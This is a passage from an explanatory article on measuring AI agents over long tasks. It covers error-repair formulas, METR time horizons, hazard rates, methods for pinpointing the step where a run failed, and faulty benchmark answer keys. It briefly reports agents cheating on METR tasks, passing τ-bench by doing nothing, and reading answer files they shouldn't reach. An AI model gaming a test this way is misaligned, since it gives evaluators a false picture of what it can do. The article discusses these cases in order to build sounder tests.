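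They present the formula as an illustration because neither of its main assumptions holds in practice. In their running-sum experiment, accuracy per step fell as the run went on. Agents also sometimes correct their own mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Adding repair

Suppose the agent slips at a rate *e* per step but notices and corrects a share *r* of its slips. Only uncorrected slips ruin the task, so

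success = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

These are the results for an agent that slips on 2% of its steps.

| Share of slips repaired | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 50% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 80% | 67% | 173 steps |
| 90% | 82% | 346 steps |

A length test therefore measures accuracy and recovery together and can't separate them. An agent that makes errors on 0.4% of its steps and corrects none of them has the same curve as one that makes errors on 2% and corrects 80% of those. In the hotel example, the first agent almost never types April instead of May, while the second does so fairly often but notices that the dates don't match the guest's message. If the booking system stopped showing the dates after each search, the first agent would do about as well as before, but the second would do much worse.

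ToolMaze's recovery rates for transient faults (81% for explicit and 28% for silent ones, with a warning) suggest how much this could matter. If agents repaired their own slips at those rates, an agent that slipped on 2% of steps would complete 68% of its 100-step tasks when the slips were explicit and 23% when they were silent. This is only an illustration, since a tool's fault isn't the same as an agent's own mistake.

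The formula also leaves out how hard each mistake is to repair and the extra steps a repair takes. Some updates can't be undone, and each step in reversing a long series of updates can itself go wrong.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs for it. Its suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranges from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

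1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate or the time from a quality check.
2. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs that cheated or ran short of tokens.
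3. A program fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. For a task of length *t*, it can be written as

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls. The program chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that have many close relatives, so that a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. Setting success to 80% gives

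80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit on random samples of the task families, tasks and runs.

METR (2026) explains that a 12-hour horizon refers to human labour, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails at some one-hour tasks and completes some that take people a day. The horizon is therefore not the length of the longest task an agent can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces it that way before describing the fit.

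METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. One broken task could also change the result considerably.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. In survival analysis, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard is constant for every minute a human would need. Its success would then fall like the amount of a radioactive substance:

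success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This is the step formula with task length measured in minutes instead of steps. It would fit agents that seldom recover from a mistake and whose tasks have many parts that must all go right.

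If the proposal is right, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, whatever the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise.

The gap is much larger for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the same analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth as long. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be almost four hours. The table compares a constant hazard with the type of curve METR uses, given a 50% horizon of 12 hours and the slope implied by METR's two horizons (*β* = 0.6).

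| Human time for the task | Success with a constant hazard | Success on METR's kind of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99.5% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |

The agent is worse than a constant hazard predicts on short tasks and better on long ones.

### Why the gap is larger than a third

One explanation is that the hazard falls during a task, so an agent that gets through the beginning becomes less likely to fail. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepted this and withdrew his earlier proposal. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter *k*. The hazard falls if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Every model had a *k* below 1, and most were around 0.6. At that value, the 80% horizon would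 be about 15% of the 50% horizon. For people, *k* was even lower, about 0.37.

But the same curve appears if every task has a constant hazard and some tasks are harder per minute than others. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. For example, half the tasks of every length might be hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half easy, with a half-life of 100 hours.

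| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 99% | 62% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 97% | 52% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 95% | 47% |

The average success rate hardly falls between four and eight hours because the agent already fails almost all the hard tasks at those lengths, and nearly all its remaining successes are on easy ones. The flat average therefore doesn't show that the agent has become more dependable. The 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is 44 minutes, again a ratio of 0.15.

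METR's results contain this kind of mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have had mixed results on far more of them.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we can't tell from curves like METR's which of the two explanations is right. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the curve could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. Ord's second paper therefore drew a stronger conclusion than the curves support.

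Repeated runs can help. If a task has half-life *a*, two runs of length *t* both succeed with probability

2^(−*t*/*a*) × 2^(−*t*/*a*) = 2^(−2*t*/*a*)

which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This is true for every value of *a*, so it is true for the average of a mixture. In the example, two runs of a four-hour task both succeed 47% of the time, the same as one run of an eight-hour task. If the hazard fell within each task, the matching single-run task would be longer than eight hours, and if it rose, shorter.

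Zhao applied this comparison to METR's public runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's older data, all five models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes showed signs of a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear, with none of the ten models above that threshold showing a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if both assumptions hold, a rising hazard could mean either that errors build up during a run or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because no task appears at more than one length.

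Part of the gap also comes from how METR fits the curve, which assumes that a capable agent almost never fails a very easy task. When an agent does fail some easy tasks, the fit has to flatten the whole curve to account for them, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this overstated Claude Opus 4.6's success on short tasks, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The ratio rose from a tenth to roughly a quarter. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, and METR's rough correction for them raised the ratio to about a sixth. Neither adjustment brings the ratio up to a third.

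### METR's values and why they move

In January, METR (2026) replaced its older set of 170 tasks with the current set of 228, most of which overlap with the old ones. These are some of the 50% horizons on each set, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
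| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% mainly because the tasks changed. Since 2024, horizons had also doubled faster on the newer tasks, every 89 days compared with every 109 days on the older ones.

The values in the table also predate a correction in March 2026. METR's program had included a penalty on steep curves, which made all the fits slightly too flat. Removing the penalty's effect lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The value of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

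Estimates of long time horizons depend on very few tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, METR has measured human times for five of those, and no task is longer than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither estimate robust.

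A few tasks can change a result even below that limit. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign of memorised answers, so the drop probably reflects how much a few tasks can matter.

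The human times are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks listed as longest probably have overestimated times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. When METR corrected for these errors, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the size of the correction is very uncertain.

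Other errors could work in the opposite direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and that counting them raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out.

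METR has since changed its task suite again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. Models also designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Because the tasks changed, horizons from the earlier suite shouldn't be plotted on the same line as the new ones without a check on models that METR has tested on both.

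### Steps, tokens, human time or dependent decisions

The choice of measure can change which of two tasks is longer. In one invented hotel job, an agent moves the bookings of 40 unrelated guests by one day. In another, one guest makes 40 requests in a row, each of which builds on the last, such as "one night later than that" or "the room next to the new one". Both jobs might take 200 actions, 60,000 tokens and three hours of a clerk's time, but the second has a longer chain of dependent decisions. Its last decision depends on everything before it, whereas no decision in the first job depends on more than four others, and 40 agents could share the work.

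METR makes the same distinction when it says that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems isn't a 1,000-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single slip can make an agent fail either hotel job. That slip spoils one booking in the first job but can spoil all the later ones in the second.

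The number of dependent decisions is therefore the best measure of task length for testing whether errors build up. It is also the hardest to count, because the tester needs to know which results each decision relies on, and another valid solution may have a shorter chain of decisions. Counting is easiest when a program generates the tasks from a graph, as in ToolMaze.

The number of steps in a task is easy to count, but it depends on the agent. One agent might make 40 separate calls, while another writes a short program that makes them all in one action. A tester can instead count the steps in a reference solution, so that the task has the same length for every agent.

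Counting steps also lets a tester observe the hazard inside a run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the step at which each agent first makes a claim, which ends its run. It estimates the hazard at each step from the agents still running. If ten of 100 agents stop at step 1 and nine of the remaining 90 at step 2, the hazard is 10% both times. Runs that reach step 20 without a claim count as censored, meaning that the event hadn't happened when observation ended. This method has the same weakness as METR's curve when applied to failures on a mixed set of tasks, because runs on the hardest tasks end first, leaving the easier ones. Comparing hazards within repeated runs of the same task avoids this problem.

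Token count measures how much text the model has to handle, which matters for memory tests. But it is a poor measure of difficulty, as the AgentLongBench results showed. A task that involves a huge document with one relevant line uses many tokens but requires few decisions.

Human time allows comparisons between very different tasks, and people outside the field can understand it. But some tasks that are quick for humans are hard for agents, such as simple spatial puzzles, and some that are slow for humans are easy for agents, such as routine arithmetic. Even within software work, difficulty for agents doesn't rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI models and compared this with the human times. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except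 between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An agent whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has thus improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which allows for this flat stretch, predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line did.

### Making a task longer without making it harder

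To isolate the effect of length, a tester needs the same task at several lengths. The running-sum test comes close because every step is the same kind of addition. Its length is the number of turns multiplied by the number of words per turn, but increasing one doesn't have the same effect as increasing the other. DeepSeek-V3 was almost perfect at turn 100 with one number per turn and a correct history, but it couldn't add even four numbers in a single turn without written reasoning. More words per turn make each turn harder, so a test of length should keep that number fixed and add turns.

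Zhao recommends nested versions of a task, in which each shorter version is the beginning of a longer one, with repeated runs at every length. The second hotel job suits this design. The guest could make one, two, four or eight linked requests, all of the same kind and about five actions each. The tester should then keep several other things equal:

- the tools, the policy and the number of records stay the same;
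- the order of the requests varies between runs, so that the later ones aren't systematically harder;
- the limits on actions and tokens grow with the number of requests, so that long runs don't fail merely because they run out;
- some short runs begin with enough unrelated text to match the context length of the long ones.

The tester also needs to know how hard each request is by itself. A program can set the booking to its correct state just before a request and start a fresh run from there. Suppose the agent handles each of the eight requests correctly in 98% of these runs. If length had no effect, it would complete the whole series about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). A result of 70% would mean something about the longer run makes the requests harder. The short runs with added text would then show whether context length alone explains the drop. A result above 85% would suggest the agent corrects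 earlier mistakes while working on later requests.

An agent that scores exactly 85% may make few slips, or it may be good at repairing them. Over 40 actions, 85% success corresponds to an uncorrected slip rate of about 0.4% per action. To find out which kind of agent it is, the tester can plant slips, for example by changing the date in one of the agent's updates, and measure how often the agent repairs them. If it repairs 80% of planted slips, the repair formula gives a total slip rate of 0.4% / (1 − 0.8), or 2% per action. This estimate assumes planted slips are as easy to notice as the agent's own, so they should resemble mistakes from its real runs.

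## Finding out why a run failed

Suppose the hotel agent takes 50 actions and puts the guest in room 31 on the third floor. The tester can see from the final-state check that the room is wrong, but not what to fix. The agent may have lost track of the guest's wheelchair, or it may have relied on a broken search that left out room 9. Its final choice may also have been sensible, because its own earlier mistake had let another guest take the last suitable room. Better notes would help with only the first of these problems.

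### Working back from the failed check

A tester can work backwards in three steps:

1. Find the first action that made success unlikely.
2. Read the exact text the model received before that action, and check whether it contained the information the agent needed.
3. If it did, put the failure in one of these classes.

| Class | Hotel example |
|---|---|
| Lost state | A message says that another guest has taken room 9, and the agent offers it anyway |
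| Forgotten instruction | The agent has read that the guest must agree to the price first, and changes the booking without asking |
| Unnoticed surprise | The search returns room 9 at −€260, and the agent offers it at that price |
| Noticed but badly handled surprise | The agent remarks that the price can't be right, then repeats the broken search ten times |
| Early surrender | The search fails once, and the agent gives up although the room calendar works |

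*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) combines the first two steps and uses a language model to look for the critical step. It prompts the model to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but still introduced the error.

None of the five classes fits if the context lacked the information. The harness may have deleted it, the agent may never have looked it up, or the test may have offered no way to find it. Testers also need a class for plain reasoning errors. Surge AI, a company that produces training data, describes such an error in a simulated computer shop, where GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". GPT-5 left out a ticket it had read, in which a customer wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier.

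In the same shop, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs". The shop's records spelled the name without a space, so the search returned nothing. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. This failure is an unnoticed surprise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same empty result and tried other searches. A change of behaviour like this counts as evidence that an agent noticed a problem, even if its reasoning never mentions it.

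### How well people and models find the decisive step

The first step of the procedure is the hardest. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure of 15–30% of their labels, and the three settled these by discussion.

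The team then asked GPT-4o to find the same agent and step. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it thought contained the mistake. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over two kinds of system and over trials where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the task's correct answer.

| Method | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
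|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |

The best method for finding the step that caused a failure was barely better than guessing, and on the longest logs (93 to 130 steps) the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero. Their judgements were more useful when combined across runs. In the system with the most failures, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, so a developer could learn which part to improve without relying on any single diagnosis.

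Later methods do better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that FAMAS, which doesn't use a language model, correctly identifies 29.3% of the steps and 57.6% of the agents responsible for failures. These averages give every run equal weight, unlike those in the table. Another method, AgentRx, first has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, such as "the guest agrees before the update". According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), it then checks every step against these rules and gives the results to a judge, so the judge has less to work out from the raw log.

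High accuracy on such labels can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step can reveal the answer. Canale and Soulis (2026) report in *ReplayRCA* that always naming the last step is right 67–96% of the time in some datasets. Planting errors in successful runs gives testers a known answer but can leave other clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined three benchmarks, including one with planted errors, and found that simple predictors that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1.

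### When a later step could have repaired the mistake

A more basic objection is that a run may have no single decisive step. According to *CatchBench* (2026), people marked 841 errors in the 148 agent runs of the TRAIL dataset, an average of almost six per run. The agent could have repaired some of these later. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would turn failure into success, and they choose the earliest such error. But their definition assumes that the agent acts correctly from then on. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive even if the agent would usually have repaired it.

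Testers can measure the chance of success at each point in a run by restoring the environment and the agent's context there, letting the same agent continue many times, and counting the successes. In one invented run, the agent moves a guest's booking to April instead of May.

| Last action kept from the failed run | Successes in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| 2. Reads the change policy | 15 |
| 3. Searches for rooms in April | 11 |
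| 4. Offers the guest a room from that list | 9 |
| 5. Moves the booking to April | 1 |
| 6. Tells the guest that everything is settled | 0 |

The agent makes its first mistake at action 3 but still recovers from it in more than half of the reruns. Action 5 makes success unlikely. The developer could try to prevent the mistake at action 3 or add a check of the dates before action 5.

Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that restarting early gives the agent another chance at every later decision, so a harmless early action can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest action at which letting the agent choose again rescues the run significantly more often than keeping the original action. Here that is action 5, where choosing again succeeds nine times out of 20, compared with only once at action 6.

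Some runs fail only because the agent makes two mistakes. For example, it might type the wrong month and later fail to read the confirmation, when doing either correctly would have saved the booking. Correcting each mistake separately makes each look fully responsible, so the blame adds up to about 200%. Shah divides the blame using Shapley values. These measure the effect of correcting one step, averaged over the possible combinations of the other steps being left as they were or chosen again. Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases, where the cause is known in advance. In one where two steps shared the blame equally, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45.

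Canale and Soulis use reruns to score diagnoses. They show a model a failed run from a simulated online shop and ask it to replace one action. A program restores the shop to the moment before that action, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action, as a placebo:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

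The placebo matters because 27.7% of reruns from a randomly chosen step succeeded without any correction. The 62 failed runs in the test averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair of the 13 models, at 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), but no two models differed significantly after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

One of these runs lasted 44 steps and failed because an email to the customer about her refunds was missing or incomplete.

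| Proposed correction | Models | Success with correction | Success with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 7 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| Rewrite the email at step 43, with other wording | 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

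If an expert had labelled step 43 as decisive, the two models that looked up the right order at step 34 would have scored zero, even though their correction worked as well as some of the rewritten emails. But a successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced action caused the failure, because a correct email can save a run that went wrong much earlier.

The answer also depends on which agent continues the run. A stronger agent might notice the April booking after action 5 and fix it, which would move the point of no return to a later action. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) has a teacher model continue both from the error and from a state where the error has been undone. It calls an error recoverable if at least half of the continuations from the error succeed. If at most a quarter of those succeed, but at least half of the continuations from the corrected state do, it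 calls the error irreversible but avoidable. It labels all other cases ambiguous rather than classifying them on weak evidence. A diagnosis of a particular agent should use that same agent to continue the run.

Rerunning the agent 20 times from every point in a 50-action run takes 1,000 partial runs. Testing the middle point first and then repeatedly halving the remaining range reduces this to about six points, or 120 reruns, but it can miss the decisive action if the agent's chance of success falls, recovers and falls again.

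### Planting one wrong value

Testers who plant an error don't need to search for the cause, and can measure how far the damage spreads. Gurram (2026) did this with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a revised version of a study first called AgentProp-Bench. A program intercepts the agent's first tool call and replaces one value with a wrong but valid one, such as changing London to Manchester. The agent then receives the result for Manchester and has to notice the error. Each run is paired with another that has the same task and model but no planted error.

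Planting an error raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs from seven models. This average understates the effect because in many runs the agent never successfully called a tool. Where it made at least one call and no call was invalid, wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Across all pairs, agents solved 516 tasks without the planted error but failed 286 of them with it. In 157 of these failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) similarly found that agents usually corrected a wrong choice of tool quickly but tended to trust the result when a value was wrong.

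Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 runs and often made up the results. The planted errors barely changed its score, and a tester who looked only at that change could have mistaken it for robustness.

Language-model judges missed most of the effect. On the same pairs, a panel of three judges found only a 2.5-percentage-point increase in wrong answers, compared with 22.0 for Gurram's program. The judges compared each answer with a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't contain the correct temperature. The program instead recalculated what the tools should have returned.

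Gurram also withdrew an earlier estimate that a wrong value had about a 62% chance of spreading, because the old measure of spread partly depended on the final answer being wrong. The new figures come from older models in a harness that didn't show them each tool's input format, so the figures don't describe current agents.

### Changing one condition at a time

To find out why an agent fails across many runs, a tester can give it one kind of help and see whether its success rate rises.

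| Help | What a rise in success suggests |
|---|---|
| Show the agent the true state before every action | It was losing track of the state |
| Replace its history with a correct one | Its earlier mistakes were causing new ones, as in the running-sum test |
| Warn it that tools may fail | It wasn't noticing faults, although ToolMaze's warning also told agents when to stop |
| Name the faulty tool | It knew something was wrong but not where |
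| Restart from a saved point with one action corrected | That action mattered |

Everything else should stay the same, including the tasks, the faults and the limits on actions. Added text can itself affect an agent, so one comparison group should receive a message of the same length with no useful information.

If the tester suspects that information was missing or badly placed, they may need to repeat only one decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) repeats the decision with an edited context, because later events in a full rerun can differ for unrelated reasons. It classifies the information in these failures as missing, degraded, buried or polluted. In the hotel example, a tester could take the saved context from just before the agent offered room 31 and add a sentence about the wheelchair. If the agent now usually offers room 9, the information was missing. If the sentence was already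 there but the agent offers room 9 only when the tester moves it closer to the end, the information was buried.

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much giving an agent the state can change the diagnosis of a failure. The agent moves around a grid to find tasks, some of which it can complete only after others. It sees which directions are open from its current square and must remember the rest. All the tasks have meaningless names, so general knowledge doesn't help.

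At each step, a program works out which kinds of move could be useful. A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful square, or if the agent keeps going over the same ground without progress. The agent doesn't have to follow a particular route. If no known task is ready to complete, the agent has to explore, and a wasted move counts as an exploration error. If the final task is ready, or the map holds nothing new, the agent should use what it knows, and a wasted move counts as an exploitation error. If exploring and using what it knows could both help, a wasted move counts as both errors.

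Across 13 models, the exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in success, and the exploitation error rate for less than 1%. An agent that never finds the tasks has few chances to misuse what it knows, so it can fail with a low exploitation error rate. The result therefore doesn't mean that using known information is unimportant.

Park and colleagues then gave two models an organised record of the squares and tasks they had already found.

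| Model | Success without record → with record | Exploration error rate without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% → 88.9% | 0.172 → 0.030 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% → 92.6% | 0.297 → 0.053 |

The record organised information that the environment had already given the agents. Much of what looked like poor exploration therefore probably happened because the agents lost track of where they had been and kept going back. A tester who looked only at the moves might have told the agent to explore more. That instruction also helped GPT-4.1, but in a separate comparison it raised success only from 63% to 80%.

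### An invented example: dividing up a 50-point loss

Suppose the hotel's room search returns false data without an error, while the room calendar still works. A tester runs the same tasks under four conditions. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Success | Gain over the row above | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, no help | 20% | – | – |
| Fault, with a warning that tools may fail | 45% | 25 points | Noticing |
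| Fault, with the search named as faulty | 60% | 15 points | Locating |
| No fault | 70% | 10 points | Replanning |

The fault lowers the score from 70 to 20, a loss of 50 points. The tester attributes 25 of those points to the agent not noticing the fault, 15 to not finding its source and 10 to not working around it. On these figures, better checking of results would help more than better planning.

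The subtraction works only if each kind of help removes one obstacle and has no other effect. A warning might also make the agent more careful with dates, which would raise its score for a reason unrelated to the fault. The tester can check for this by giving the same warning in runs without a fault. If success rises from 70% to 75% in those runs, some of the 25 points credited to noticing the fault probably came from other effects of the warning.

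The order of the conditions matters too. If the tester instead began by telling the agent, "If the search is down, use the calendar," an agent that believes the false data would never follow this advice. Success might stay at 20%, and replanning would seem to contribute nothing to the failures. The 10 points measure how much success is lost to replanning problems when the agent already knows which tool is broken.

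Even those 10 points may be partly due to a longer route, as in PlanBench-XL. If success is 62% when the tester removes the search tool completely, the longer route accounts for 8 of the 10 points.

Finally, each condition needs enough runs to tell a real difference from chance. With 100 independent runs per condition, the 10-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about ±13 points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs per condition, the margin is about ±4 points.

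## Checking that the test measures what it claims to

An agent sometimes fails a run without doing anything wrong. The answer key may contain an error, the simulated user may have asked for the wrong thing, or a server may have gone down. A pass can also mislead, for example if the agent found the answer in a file it should not have been able to open.

### Wrong answer keys

In one of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The airline's policy allows a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation. The answer key nevertheless requires a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

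Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found this error when they reviewed every airline and shop task by hand. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked a necessary detail, such as which of two credit cards to charge. Rabanser and colleagues count 24 airline tasks in which this review found errors, and used only the other 26 in their reliability study. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 airline tasks in their own audit: nine keys that contradict the policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight errors in the database or the grading.

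Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions. These are average success rates in percent over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |

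GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after they were corrected. With only 50 tasks, the original differences between models could easily be chance, but GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen on the corrected set is harder to explain that way. Some of GPT-5's improvement may come from the fuller instructions, which can make a task easier as well as fairer.

Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks instead of correcting them. Accuracy rose for every agent, and the agents' confidence ratings matched their results better, because a confident agent no longer lost marks for a correct solution. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which makes sense, since an agent that always fails a broken task counts as consistent. Princeton's leaderboard pages list a best accuracy of 58.8% on all 50 tasks (*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*) and 83.1% on the 26 that remained (*Benchmark: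 τ-bench (airline, clean)*).

Kirgis and colleagues report that average pass^5 across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the 25 faulty tasks, which were half of the total. If agents had never solved a faulty task in all five attempts, removing those tasks would have doubled the average to 41.6%, close to the reported figure.

However, the audit started with tasks that nearly every agent failed and covered only failed runs, so it could find faults that lower scores but would miss faults that raise them. Removing tasks because agents fail them also raises the average score, even if some of those tasks were fair, so someone has to confirm each fault by hand.

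Even careful reviewers disagree about what counts as a fault. The two audits reached different verdicts on 9 of the 50 airline tasks. Both flagged 20 tasks as faulty, and only one audit flagged each of the other 9. A cautious tester could report scores without the 20 tasks, and again without all 29, to see whether the ranking changes.

### Passing by doing nothing

The airline tasks also contain an error that favours the agents. In 38% of them, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the correct result is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that returns an empty reply passes all of these tasks. That agent scores 38%, which is higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

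The same flaw would affect the hotel tasks in which no suitable room is free, because an agent that never opens the booking leaves the records as they should be. A tester can detect the problem by checking whether an agent that does nothing passes, and can fix it by also requiring evidence of the work, such as a search for rooms and a correct explanation to the guest.

Zhu and colleagues built a three-part checklist from problems like these. The first part covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. The second covers outcome validity, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. The third covers reporting. The checks below are some of the most important for agents that change records, illustrated with invented hotel examples.

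| Part | Check | How the hotel test could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | Old data is gone before each run | A hold from the last run still blocks room 9 |
| Task validity | The agent can't reach the answers | The expected database is in a folder the agent can read |
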